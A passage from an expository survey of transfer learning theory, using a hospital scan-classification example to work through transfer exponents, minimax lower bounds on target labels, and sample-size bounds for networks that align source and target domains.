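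The allowance for chance in step 2 is about √(qA) + A. Here q is the share of source scans on which the two classifiers disagree, and A is about (v ln(n_S/v) + ln(1/δ))/n_S. For v = 100, a million source labels and δ = 0.05, A is 0.0009. A classifier that disagrees with the source winner on 1% of scans therefore stays if its source error is at most 0.4 percentage points higher than the winner's.

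If the same classifier is best in both domains, step 2 probably keeps it, so step 3 does about as well as training on the target alone. Every classifier that step 2 keeps also has a low source error, which limits its target error to an amount that depends on ρ. When ρ is small, all of these classifiers have low target error, and step 3 makes little difference. When ρ is large, some may have high target error, and choosing a good one depends mostly on the target labels.

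If the best source and target classifiers differ, step 2 may discard the best target classifier. The hospital can avoid this risk by swapping the datasets: it keeps the classifiers whose target error is close to the lowest, then picks the one with the lowest source error. At worst, this gives the same guarantee as target labels alone, up to a constant, so it prevents serious negative transfer. However, both versions require searching a whole class of classifiers, which nobody can do exactly for a large network.

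The hospital could instead use cross-validation, which seems simpler. It would train one classifier on each dataset, test both on held-out target scans and keep the one that scores higher. But choosing this way adds an error of order 1/√n_T, which can be much larger than the error of the source-trained classifier. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 10% of scans, and the source-trained one is 0.5 percentage points more accurate. On 1,000 held-out scans, chance typically shifts the measured difference by 1 point, so the hospital would pick the worse classifier about 31% of the time.

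Hanneke and Kpotufe correct this by making the source-trained classifier the default. The hospital switches to the target-trained classifier only if the source-trained one has a higher target error by more than chance could explain. If the source-trained classifier is better, the hospital almost always keeps it. If it is worse by too little to detect, keeping it adds no more error than the hospital would expect from training on target labels alone.

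Training on both datasets pooled together is also common. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* proves that pooling is nearly optimal when labels have little noise and the best classifier is the same in every domain. With noisier labels, pooling can fail because chance differences between classifiers on a large source dataset outweigh real differences on a small target dataset. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate in the source domain but disagree on 10% of 100,000 source scans. Their source mistake counts typically differ by about 100 through chance. If one is 20 percentage points more accurate in the target domain, it makes only about 80 fewer mistakes on 400 target scans.

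Some methods adapt to more than ρ. Cai and Wei's method adds nearest neighbours from both datasets one at a time until the evidence for one label is clear. It loses only a logarithmic factor for not knowing γ or the smoothness. *Help Me Help You* gives a procedure that also achieves nearly the full benefit of the strong regime. The procedure is mostly theoretical, but for linear regression it reduces to a problem that standard software can solve efficiently. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) reports that a single weighted support vector machine can reach the best rate when the source boundary is rotated by an unknown angle.

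### Buying labels at different prices

If the hospital can still buy source labels, it has to choose between those and target labels. With clean labels, reaching an excess error of ε takes about v/ε target labels or v/ε^ρ source labels. Suppose v is 100, ε is 0.05, a target label costs $20 and a source label costs $0.50.

| Purchase | Labels | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target labels only | 2,000 | $40,000 |
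| Source labels only, ρ = 1 | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| Source labels only, ρ = 2 | 40,000 | $20,000 |
| Source labels only, ρ = 4 | 16 million | $8 million |

Source labels are cheaper when a target label costs more than (1/ε)^(ρ − 1) times as much as a source label. For ρ = 2, the break-even ratio is 20 at ε = 0.05 and 100 at ε = 0.01, so a stricter accuracy requirement favours target labels.

Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a way to buy labels without knowing ρ. In each round, the hospital spends equal amounts on source and target labels, doubling the amount every time. It then checks whether either dataset is sufficient by itself. To check the source dataset, it measures how much the trained classifier disagrees, on unlabelled target scans, with each of the other classifiers that fit the source labels about equally well. If none disagrees on more than ε/4 of those scans, the hospital can stop,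 because it no longer matters which classifier is best. The total cost is within a constant and logarithmic factor of the cheaper of two options, buying only source labels or only target labels.

For v = 100, ε = 0.05 and constants set to 1, this check needs about 6,000 unlabelled target scans, and the second hospital has 20,000. The check can also rank several possible sources, with the smallest disagreement indicating the best one. But it is valid only if the same classifier is best in both domains. If radiologists at the two hospitals follow different rules, all the classifiers that fit the source can agree and still be wrong. For networks, the hospital could compare several training runs, but that gives only a lower limit on the disagreement.

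### Choosing the model as well

All these results assume a fixed class H, but engineers usually also choose the network's size, which changes ρ. For small two-layer networks with one input, Hanneke and colleagues construct sources and targets where a wider network has a larger ρ but its best source classifier has a lower target error. A wider network that would do better with unlimited source data can therefore do worse with the data available.

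Without outside knowledge, no method can always choose the class that transfers best. The proof uses two nested classes, each with v = 1, where one has a larger ρ but a learner can't tell which from the data. With exponents of 1 and 2, a million source labels and at most 176 target labels, someone who knew which class transfers better could reach an excess error of about one in a million. Without that knowledge, the guarantee is of the order of one in a thousand, ignoring constants. The gap can become arbitrarily large as the exponents and sample sizes vary.

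Hanneke and colleagues also prove that a hospital can match, up to logarithmic factors, the better of two rates, that of the smallest class containing the best source classifier and that from target labels alone. In the worst case, then, choosing the network's size on source data and keeping a network trained on target labels as a fallback is about as good as any other method. To do better, the hospital needs a reason to think that a particular size transfers well, such as results from a similar pair of hospitals.

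## Lower bounds on target labels for small networks

The results on the transfer exponent don't specify their constants, so they can't show whether a hospital needs 4,000 target labels or 400. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound with explicit constants for linear regression and for two kinds of small network. The bound holds even when the best source model differs from the best target model.

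### The models and the quantities in the bound

Suppose the second hospital wants to predict ten numerical measurements, such as the width of the heart, from 100 features of each scan. In each domain, the measurements are the output of a true model plus random noise of variance σ². The source and target models have the same structure but different weights, and the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The theorem covers three structures:

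- linear regression
- a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in which the output weights are known and the method learns the hidden weights
- the same network with the hidden weights known, so that the method learns only the output weights, much like refitting the final layer of a pretrained network

The loss is the squared error summed over the outputs. With ten outputs and σ² = 1, noise contributes an unavoidable 10. All the errors below exclude this contribution.

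Four other quantities appear in the bound:

- Δ is the largest distance allowed between the source and target weights. For linear regression and for a learned final layer, this distance is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two true models' predictions on target inputs. Using the true source model on the target therefore gives an excess error of at most Δ².
- m, the effective dimension, is the number of learned weights minus one, not counting directions in which the inputs never vary. Here it is 100 × 10 − 1 = 999, or about 1,000.
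- r_S and r_T convert examples into effective examples. For linear regression r_T is 1, and r_S is the largest ratio of source variance to target variance in any direction. If source inputs have twice the variance of target inputs, r_S is 2, because inputs that are more spread out determine the weights more precisely.

For a learned final layer, r_S compares the variances of the hidden features instead. For learned hidden weights, the size of the output weights multiplies both coefficients.

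### Three regimes

Take all pairs of source and target models at a distance of at most Δ. If m is at least 20, then for any method the worst-case excess error over these pairs is at least:

| Distance | Lower bound on excess error |
| --- | --- |
| Large: Δ ≥ √(0.69σ²m / (r_T n_T)) | σ²m / (256 r_T n_T) |
| Moderate: between the other two | (Δ²/100) × (1 − 0.8 r_T n_T Δ² / (σ²m)) |
| Small: Δ < (1/45) × √(σ²m / (r_S n_S + r_T n_T)) | Δ²/1000 + 0.006σ²m / (r_S n_S + r_T n_T) |

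In a single domain, least squares has an excess error of about σ²m/n_T. The bound for large distances has the same form with a smaller constant, and it does not depend on the amount of source data. When the distance is small, effective source and target examples count equally.

Let σ² = 1, m = 1,000 and r_S = r_T = 1, with 1,000 target labels and 100,000 source labels. The boundaries between the regimes are then at Δ = 0.83 and Δ = 0.0022. The bound is 0.0039 for Δ = 1, 0.0020 for Δ = 0.5 and 0.00006 for Δ = 0.001. At Δ = 0.5, the formula does not depend on n_S, so the bound would still be 0.0020 with a billion source labels.

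A NeurIPS reviewer of *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (2020) objected that the bound jumps between regimes. In this example, it drops from 0.00006 to 0.00000005 as Δ passes 0.0022. A larger Δ only adds pairs of models to the family, which can't make the worst case easier, so the small-distance value remains a valid lower bound for every larger Δ. The hospital can therefore use whichever value is higher. The moderate-distance formula gives the higher value only from about Δ = 0.08.

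### Why source labels run out

The proof extends the two-worlds argument to many possible target models. All of them are paired with the same source model, so a learner can distinguish them only by using target labels.

With the numbers above and Δ = 1, the proof uses at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate target models, any two of which are at least 0.21 apart. Given the estimate from any training method, we can guess the true model by picking the closest candidate. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is at least 0.104 from the true model, so the excess error is at least 0.104², or about 0.011.

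Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits how often the guess can be right. Identifying one candidate among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 693 units of information (in natural logarithms), and 1,000 noisy target labels supply at most 347. The guess is therefore wrong at least about half the time, which gives an average excess error of at least 0.0054. The theorem states the rounded-down bound of 0.0039.

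All the candidates must lie within Δ of the shared source model. At Δ = 0.5 they must be closer together, so mistaking one for another causes less error and the bound is lower. For very small Δ, the proof instead gives each candidate its own source model. Source labels then help to identify the right candidate, which is why n_S appears in the small-distance bound.

*Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) uses the same two constructions for linear regression with several sources and only a few relevant inputs. In one, every source model is zero and only the target model varies. In the other, all domains share one model, and the bound depends on the total number of examples.

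### From an error to a number of labels

Solving the large-distance formula for n_T gives the number of target labels that is necessary for a worst-case excess error of at most ε:

n_T ≥ σ²m / (256 r_T ε).

This applies when ε is at most about Δ²/177, since otherwise the distance does not count as large. For σ² = 1, m = 1,000 and r_T = 1:

| Excess error ε | Necessary target labels | Smallest Δ for which this holds | Target labels for least squares without source data |
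| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 39 | 4.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 391 | 1.3 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,906 | 0.42 | 1,000,000 |

If the hospital knows only that Δ is at most 0.5 and wants an excess error of 0.001, no method can guarantee this with fewer than 3,906 target labels, however many source labels the hospital has. For an excess error of 0.01, the theorem doesn't prove that the hospital needs any target labels, because at Δ = 0.5 the bound never exceeds 0.0025, even when n_T is zero.

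The lower bound is 256 times smaller than the number of labels least squares needs, and most of that gap is an artifact of the proof. A hospital that collected 3,906 labels because of this theorem could not be sure they were enough.

### A method that nearly reaches the limit

The lower bound needs a matching upper bound to show how much source data help. For linear regression, Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues come close to one in *A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning* (2022). They fit one model to each domain and average the two sets of weights, giving the source model a larger share in directions where the source inputs are more spread out. The worst-case error of this estimator is at most about 26 times their own lower bound.

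Their general formula treats each direction separately. If the inputs are equally spread out and the labels equally noisy in both domains, it simplifies to

1 / (excess error) = n_T / (σ²m) + 1 / (Δ² + σ²m/n_S).

The first term on the right is what the target labels contribute, and the second is what the source contributes. In this guarantee, the source data can therefore replace

σ²m / (Δ² + σ²m/n_S)

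target labels. With the same numbers as before:

| Δ | Lower bound, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues | Lower bound, Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues | Guaranteed error of the averaged model | Target labels that 100,000 source labels replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.019 | 0.50 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.0078 | 0.21 | 3,800 |
| 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.0004 | 0.0099 | 100,000 |

At Δ = 0.5, the source data reduce the guaranteed error from about 1 to 0.21. Unlimited source data would reduce it only to 0.20, because source data can replace at most σ²m/Δ² = 4,000 target labels. To reach an error of 0.1, the hospital needs about 6,200 target labels with the source data and 10,000 without.

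Linear classification has a similar limit. In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, the source data are worth I target labels, up to constants, where

1/I = 1/(s²n_S) + τ²/s².

Here s is the strength of the source signal relative to the target's, and τ limits how far the source boundary can tilt away from the target boundary. With s = 1 and τ = 0.05, 100,000 source labels are equivalent to 398 target labels, and no number of source labels is equivalent to more than 400.

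The formula of Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues also rules out negative transfer in the worst case if the hospital knows an upper limit on Δ. Pooling the data lacks this protection, and at Δ = 2 it can give an error of 3.9, compared with about 1 for the target labels alone and 0.80 for the averaged model.

The hospital doesn't know Δ, so it has to estimate it. In simulations with 20 features, 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels, Δ was estimated by cross-validation. When the domains were very similar, the averaged model had an error of 2.3, slightly worse than the 1.9 of the best simple method (source only, target only or pooled). When the distance between the domains was nine times as large, its error was 12.4, against 18.6 for the best simple method. On real taxi prices, with 1,000 UberX rides as the source and 100 Lyft rides as the target, its average error was 28.5, against 34.5 for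 pooling, though results varied a lot between samples.

The same paper shows that the bound of Mousavi Kalan and colleagues can be arbitrarily loose when the source covers some directions much better than others. Suppose the source variance is 100 times the target variance in one direction and equal to it in every other direction. Then r_S is 100, so the bound counts each source example as 100 target examples, although this is true in only one direction.

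### Experiments on images and simulated data

Mousavi Kalan and colleagues tested their distance on five sets of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five classes. Cat breeds were the source, and dog breeds, big cats, butterflies and planes were the targets. They extracted features from each photograph with a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet. They then trained a network with one hidden layer on each set, using the same fixed output weights and the same starting weights.

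| Target | Distance from cat breeds | Estimated noise σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog breeds | 11.62 | 0.2095 |
| Big cats | 12.35 | 0.1834 |
| Butterflies | 13.48 | 0.1653 |
| Planes | 16.41 | 0.1703 |

They also tested the network trained on cat breeds directly on the four targets. Its loss was lowest on big cats, higher on butterflies and highest of these three on planes, the same order as their distances. It did worse on dog breeds than on butterflies although dog breeds are closer, which the paper attributes to the noisier dog labels. This is weak evidence, because there are only four pairs and VGG16 had already been trained on ImageNet. Calculating the distances also required a network trained on each target's labels, so a hospital couldn't use this distance to decide how many labels to collect.

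The published version of the paper compares the lower bounds with measured errors for up to 200 target labels. The bounds include the noise term, which Mousavi Kalan and colleagues estimate from the validation loss of a network trained on the full target set. Part of any agreement between the bounds and the measured errors therefore comes from this estimate.

The simulations cover a wider range of distances. One uses linear regression with 200 inputs, 30 outputs and σ = 1. The paper gives the distances of its two targets from the source as 0.018 and 117, although the random weight changes it describes would produce larger ones. As the number of source labels rose from 0 to 500, with target labels fixed at 50, the error kept falling for the near target but levelled off for the far one. Adding target labels, with source labels fixed at 50, reduced the error for both. A network with 30 hidden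 units and one output behaved the same way.

Another simulation used 300 source labels and 20 target labels, and varied the distance. The error grew roughly with the square of the distance and then levelled off, as the theorem suggests. The method tuned the weight of the source loss on 50 further target labels, more than the 20 it used for training.

A NeurIPS reviewer points out that a plateau for one method in the experiments doesn't prove that every method would have one. The lower bound and the guarantee for the averaged model together give better evidence for the plateau.

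### The problem with learned hidden weights

Distance between weights translates exactly into prediction error for linear regression and for a learned final layer, but not for learned hidden weights. For example, swapping two hidden units that have the same output weight changes the network's weights without changing any of its predictions, so two networks can have weights that are far apart and still make identical predictions.

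The theorem deals with this by multiplying the bound by σ_min²/4, where σ_min is the smallest factor by which the output layer can scale a difference between hidden-layer outputs. But if a network has more hidden units than outputs, the output layer cancels some differences completely, so σ_min is zero and the bound contains only the unavoidable noise. Nearly all networks in use have more hidden units than outputs, including the simulated one, which has 30 hidden units and one output. The explicit counts therefore apply to linear models and to final layers on fixed features, but not to ordinary networks with trained hidden layers.

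Another NeurIPS reviewer calls both network models very artificial and asks where they would arise. The version with fixed hidden weights is fairly realistic, because many hospitals would freeze a pretrained network and refit its last layer. Its assumption of Gaussian inputs is less realistic, since the features of real scans may not be Gaussian. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results for deep networks.

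### Classification and deeper networks

*Statistical Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Binary Classification* (Mousavi Kalan, Soltanolkotabi and Avestimehr, 2022) extends the theorem to yes-or-no labels. It measures distance as the angle between the source and target weights, divided by 180 degrees. With d features, the lower bound on how often the learned classifier disagrees with the best one is of order d/n_T at large distances and d/(n_S + n_T) at small ones. The constant is unspecified, and the bound is probably too low by more than a constant factor, because with noisy labels of this kind the disagreement usually falls only as √(d/n_T).

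The distance was tested on DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles. The target task was to tell clocks from ambulances in clip art. The distance was 0.35 for a source with sketches of the same two objects, 0.41 for clocks and apples, and 0.48 for two unrelated categories. Closer sources gave lower errors when target labels were scarce. But even a distance of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees, so the weights were very different although the task was the same. The angle seems a poor guide to how useful each source is, even though it ranked these three correctly.

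Most theoretical results for deeper networks are upper bounds. In *Transfer Learning in Nonparametric Regression with Deep ReLU Networks*, Ren, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2026) prove error rates for a method that trains one network on all groups and another on each group's deviation from the first. They do not claim these rates are optimal, and they note that lower bounds for their class of functions are known only in very specific cases.

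*SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds for a fine-tuned network that match up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that a few hidden factors, plus separate noise in each variable, generate the p input variables. The lower bound holds for any method that uses the source and target data, and it includes a term of order 1/p that more labels can't reduce.

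These bounds are stated in terms of the functions to be learned, not the depth and width of a network. There still seems to be no lower bound on the number of target labels an ordinary deep network needs when it also has source data.

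## Sample sizes for networks that align the two domains

The lower bounds with explicit constants apply only to linear models and very small networks. For deeper networks that align the two domains, Vural and Karaca prove upper bounds that require n_S, N_S and N_T to grow as L²w² for depth L and width w, as in a single domain. The bounds set no minimum for n_T, the number of labelled target examples, but when n_T is small, the guarantee depends almost entirely on an assumption about alignment that the hospital can't check.

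### The network and its training loss

In this kind of network, each scan passes through three parts:

1. Common layers, usually from a pretrained network, process scans from both hospitals in the same way.
2. L − 1 fully connected layers of width w follow, with one set of weights for the first hospital and another for the second.
3. A final layer classifies scans from both hospitals.

The separate weights let the network transform each hospital's scans differently, for instance to compensate for different scanners. The most general version of the theory allows the two hospitals' inputs to have different formats.

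Training minimises the weighted sum introduced earlier, in which the target loss has weight α and the source loss has weight 1 − α. In this section, D means the distance between the two sets of features, not the classifier-based divergence. It comes in two versions:

- In the MMD version, the method computes the squared MMD after each of the L − 1 separate layers and adds them up.
- In the adversarial version, a domain classifier with K layers of its own receives the features just before the final layer. For the theorem, D is the difference between its average outputs at the two hospitals. If it outputs 0.7 on average for target scans and 0.4 for source scans, D is 0.3.

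### From training loss to target loss

The main assumption is that there is a constant R such that, for every choice of weights, the source loss and the target loss differ by at most R·D. If R is 2 and D is 0.1, a network's loss at the second hospital is within 0.2 of its loss at the first.

The bound then takes four steps:

1. Write the target loss as α × target loss + (1 − α) × target loss.
2. In the second part, replace the target loss with source loss + R·D, which is at least as large.
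3. The total is now the weighted loss on the two domains plus (1 − α)·R·D.
4. With enough labelled examples, the weighted loss on the training data is within ε of the true weighted loss.

So with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ (1 − α) × source training loss + α × target training loss + (1 − α)·R·D + ε.

Suppose α is 0.1, the training losses are 0.05 on the source and 0.15 on the target, R·D is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. The target loss is then at most 0.045 + 0.015 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.34.

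Here ε limits the gap between a network's true loss and its own training loss, whereas in the standard count it limits the gap to the best network in the class. The bound therefore holds for any network that training produces, but it is low only if that network fits the labels and aligns the features well.

The hospital knows only the value of D it measures on N_S and N_T scans, not the true D. Using the measured value adds another (1 − α)·R·ε to the bound. With R = 2, this term is 0.18, which raises the bound in the example from 0.34 to 0.52.

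### Where L²w² comes from

By Hoeffding's inequality, if a fixed network's loss lies between 0 and A, its average loss on n examples differs from its expected loss by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²/A²). But training chooses among infinitely many networks, so the guarantee has to cover all of them. The proof picks C networks, where C is called the covering number, such that every other network is close to one of them, and multiplies the probability by C. The number of examples needed then grows as ln C.

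If each weight is restricted to a grid of g values, a network with p weights has g^p possible settings. C is this number, so ln C is p × ln g. For L layers of width w, p is about Lw², which accounts for the w² and one factor of L.

The other factor of L comes from the fineness of the grid. A small change to a first-layer weight can grow in every later layer. If no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, a layer of width w can multiply a change by up to about w. In a network with four layers of 512 units, three layers follow the first, so the change can grow by a factor of 512³, or 134 million. The grid spacing has to be that much smaller than the change allowed in the output. In general, g grows roughly as w^L, so ln g grows as L × ln w. The full result of Vural and Karaca is that the sample sizes are at most of order

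(L²w² ln w + Lw² ln(L/ε)) / ε².

In the single-domain derivation, the second factor of L had a similar origin, because an early weight affects what every later layer computes.

Using two domains doesn't change how the required sample size scales. The source layers and the shared classifier form a network of L layers, and the number of source labels needed depends only on that network. The same is true of the target layers and the target labels. The proof therefore applies a single-domain argument once to each domain.

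The distance D needs a separate argument, because training could also find features that align the two domains on the sampled scans but not in general. In the MMD version, a change of size t in the features can move them by about √t in the kernel space, so the grid needs a precision of ε² instead of ε, which only doubles a logarithmic term. In the adversarial version, the domain classifier's K layers add to the depth.

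| Count | MMD version | Adversarial version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n_S | L²w²/ε² | L²w²/ε² |
| N_S and N_T | L²w²/ε² | (L + K)²w²/ε² |
| n_T | no minimum | no minimum |

For four layers of 512 units and ε = 0.05, the full formula gives about 12 billion examples, with the unknown constants set to 1. A domain classifier with three layers raises N_S and N_T to about 36 billion. The corresponding single-domain count was lower, at 1.7 billion target labels, mostly because the single-domain table left out the logarithm. Alignment therefore lets the first hospital supply the labels, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of labelled data in the guarantee.

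Other assumptions give slower growth. Vural and Karaca cite a result by Deng and colleagues in which the sampling error for two-layer ReLU networks scales as √(w/n), so the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the width. That result uses a different distance and doesn't cover learning the alignment. The grid argument also gives slower growth if the limit on each weight shrinks as 1/w. Layers then can't amplify changes, and the number of examples grows roughly as Lw² instead of L²w², so the limit on the size of the weights may matter as much as the number of weights.

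For the MMD version, N_S and N_T may have to grow faster with depth than the theorem's L². The theorem treats the spread of the features in the kernel space as a constant, but the method adds up distances over L − 1 layers, so the total spread can grow with L.

### Why the theorem sets no minimum for n_T

The target loss enters the bound with weight α, so an error in measuring it matters only α times as much. The proof allows each hospital half of ε, which means that the average loss on the labelled target scans may be off by ε/(2α). Half of that covers the gaps in the grid, and the other half, ε/(4α), covers chance. Putting t = ε/(4α) into Hoeffding's inequality and multiplying by C gives a failure probability of at most

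2C × e^(−n_T ε² / (8α²A²)).

If the target labels may use up half of δ, this has to be at most δ/2, so

n_T ≥ 8α²A² ln(4C/δ) / ε².

The source labels must satisfy the same inequality with 1 − α in place of α. Vural and Karaca state only how the sample sizes scale, so the numbers below are calculated from their theorem with A = 1, ε = 0.1, R·D = 0.2 and the logarithm held at 1,000.

| α | Target labels | Source labels | Shift term (1 − α)·R·D | Shift term + ε |
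| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 648,000 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 800,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At α = 1, the theorem is an ordinary single-domain bound. Reducing α to 0.1 cuts the number of target labels by a factor of 100, but adds nine tenths of the shift term to the guarantee. Setting the logarithm to 1,000 is also optimistic, because that value suits a model with perhaps a hundred weights. The logarithm is about 30 million for the network with four layers of 512 units.

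For small α, even the 8,000 labels have little effect. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average on the target labels can't be off by more than 1. At α = 0.05, that error changes the weighted loss by at most 0.05, which is the half of ε that the proof allows. The guarantee therefore holds at α = 0.05 with as few as one target label. The shift term is then 0.19, and adding ε gives 0.29. Collecting 8,000 target labels and raising α to 0.1 lowers the total to 0.28.

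The theorem has no minimum for n_T because a small α makes the guarantee depend little on the target labels. The guarantee is then close to the one for no target labels, in which the target loss is at most the source loss plus R·D.

A small α doesn't reduce the number of unlabelled scans needed either. The second hospital has 20,000 scans, but with the same logarithm of 1,000, a feature spread of 1 and ε = 0.1, measuring the MMD takes about 13 million from each hospital. Measuring the adversarial distance takes about 7 million if the domain classifier's output lies between 0 and 1.

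### When the bound favours target labels alone

The same formula gives a point at which source data stop helping. With n_T target labels and α = 1, the guarantee allows a gap of

√(8A² ln(4C/δ) / n_T)

between training loss and target loss. If this is smaller than R·D, giving any weight to the source makes the guarantee worse, assuming that the network fits the training data equally well for every α. The two are equal at

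n_T = 8A² ln(4C/δ) / (R·D)²,

which is 200,000 in the example. This explains why α = 0.5 looks unimpressive in the table. It needs 200,000 labels from each hospital and allows a gap of 0.20, but 200,000 target labels alone also give 0.20.

Below that number, source data do improve the guarantee. With 8,000 target labels and no source data, the permitted gap is 1, which guarantees nothing. Adding 648,000 source labels reduces the gap to 0.28. This improvement is real if the assumption about R holds, but nearly all of it comes from that assumption.

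### Setting α for a given number of labels

Vural and Karaca recommend making α proportional to √n_T because the inequality for n_T depends on α²/n_T. A hospital that collects four times as many target labels can therefore double α without weakening the guarantee. Their formula also makes α proportional to 1/(Lw). If the hospital doubles the network's width and keeps the same labels, it should halve α, because a larger network can more easily overfit the target labels.

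The formula gives an upper limit on α, not its best value. Smaller values also satisfy the theorem, although they increase the shift term. For the network with four layers of 512 units, the limit is about 0.0003 when there are 200 target labels, ε = 0.1 and the constants are set to 1. This limit is lower than necessary, since the guarantee holds for any α up to 0.05 when the loss is at most 1.

The rule is more useful in relative terms. Suppose the two networks in the proof have similar covering numbers. The sampling errors from the two hospitals are then equal when

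α = √n_T / (√n_T + √n_S).

With 200 target labels and 100,000 source labels, the square-root rule gives an α of 0.043. Pooling the labels would give the target a weight of 200/100,200, or 0.002. Each target label therefore counts about 22 times as much as a source label under the rule.

### An older bound for the same weighted loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already analysed a weighted sum of source and target losses in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their result applies to a fixed class of classifiers with VC dimension v and doesn't include learning the features. In the form that Vural and Karaca quote, leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error of the classifier with the lowest weighted training loss is at most

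√(v + ln(1/δ)) × √(α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) + (1 − α)·G.

The first term is the sampling error. G is the error added by the shift, made up of the classifier-based divergence, the combined error λ of the best shared classifier, and an allowance for error in estimating the divergence from unlabelled scans.

It is easy to see from this formula when source data stop helping. Starting from α = 1, moving a little weight to the source reduces the sampling error at a rate of √((v + ln(1/δ))/n_T) and increases the shift term at a rate of G. The move pays only if the first rate is higher, which means only if n_T is below

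n* = (v + ln(1/δ)) / G².

At n* or above, the best choice is α = 1, and the hospital should ignore the source. Below n*, setting the derivative to zero gives

α = n_T/(n_T + n_S) × (1 + n_S / √(n*(n_T + n_S) − n_T n_S)).

If the shift does no harm, n* is infinite and the best α is n_T/(n_T + n_S), which is the same as pooling all the labels. A larger shift makes the best α larger.

With D/2 = 0.20 and λ = 0.03, as in the earlier example, G is 0.23 if we ignore the allowance for estimating the divergence. For the final layer (v = 1,025), with 100,000 source labels and δ = 0.05, n* is then about 19,400.

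| Target labels | α if pooled | Best α | Bound with best α | Bound from target labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.33 | 2.27 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 19,400 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

With the same G, n* is about 76 labels for a single cut-off. For the network with a VC dimension of 4.2 million, n* is about 79 million labels, so by this bound the second hospital would never have enough labels to ignore the source data.

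Under both bounds, the best α falls as target labels become scarcer, but at different rates. Between 200 and 2,000 target labels, it rises about tenfold under the older bound, roughly in proportion to n_T, and about threefold under the square-root rule. The square-root rule keeps the target's contribution to the sampling error constant, whereas the best α under the older bound allows more sampling error in return for a smaller shift term. A hospital that tuned α on 200 labels and now has 800 in total could reasonably try values between two and four times as large.

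| | Vural and Karaca | Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | Learned, with separate layers for each hospital | Fixed |
| Cost of the shift | (1 − α)·R·D | (1 − α)·G |
| Part nobody can estimate without target labels | R | λ |
| Growth of α when n_T is small | √n_T | About n_T |
| Target labels above which the bound favours ignoring the source | 8A² ln(4C/δ)/(R·D)² | (v + ln(1/δ))/G² |

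In both bounds, source data stop helping once the target labels alone reduce the sampling error to the size of the error from the shift. The results on the transfer exponent support this when the best source classifier has an excess error of that size on the target. But a bound may greatly overstate the error from the shift, which makes n* too low.

In the earlier example with source scores from 0 to 2 and target scores from 0 to 1, D/2 is 0.50, so n* is about 16. In that example, 100,000 source labels are worth about 50,000 target labels, but a hospital following this rule would discard its source data once it had 16 target labels.

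### The constant R

R is the weakest part of the theorem. A single R has to work for every network in the class, including badly aligned ones that training would never produce. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the source and target features match perfectly, but the classifier is right on every source scan and wrong on every target scan. D is then 0 while the losses differ by 1, so no finite R is large enough.

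Separate layers for each hospital make such failures easier. If half the scans at each hospital show pneumonia, flexible target layers could align the features while swapping scans that show pneumonia with those that don't. The theorem applies only if the class of networks is too limited to contain such a network.

Experiments suggest this is also a problem in practice. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019) finds that adversarial alignment can become much less accurate if the layers that produce the features are too flexible. The networks it studies have a fixed total depth, so aligning at a later layer leaves more layers for the features and fewer for the classifier. It proposes aligning several layers at once, which restricts the deeper feature layers. The MMD version also aligns every separate layer, so it may benefit in the same way.

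A larger network can therefore weaken the guarantee, because it needs more examples and may have a larger R. The L²w² scaling includes only the need for more examples, since the theorem treats R as a constant.

Target labels give only partial information about R. If a trained network has a source loss of 0.05, a target loss of 0.17 and a distance of 0.1, then R is at least 1.2. Another network in the class might require an R of 10. Vural and Karaca point out that the distance in their bound comes directly from the aligned training data, which is an advantage over many older bounds. But the bound multiplies that distance by R, so like some bounds in the survey by Redko and colleagues, it contains a term that can't be determined from the data.

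The theorem probably also understates how much a few target labels help. Suppose training could reach either the correct alignment or the reversed one. The reversed one would get nearly every labelled target scan wrong, so at α = 0.05 its weighted training loss would be about 0.05 higher, which may be enough for training to prefer the correct one. The guarantee does not reflect this benefit, because R covers both alignments even if the labels rule one out.

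### Other limits on using the numbers

The theorem leaves out the common layers and treats their outputs as the input data, so L counts only the layers after them, often two or three. This reduces the required sample sizes, but they are still too large. Two layers of width 256 need about 185 million examples at ε = 0.1, with the constants set to 1. Leaving out the common layers is harmless if they were trained on unrelated images. If engineers fine-tuned them on the same 100,000 source scans, the source training loss would be misleadingly low, and the theorem would no longer apply as stated.

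The required number of labels also depends on A, the largest possible loss. The worked numbers use A = 1, but networks usually train on cross-entropy, which can be much larger when a network is confidently wrong. If the scores of the two classes can differ by 10, the loss can reach about 10, and the network needs 100 times as many labels.

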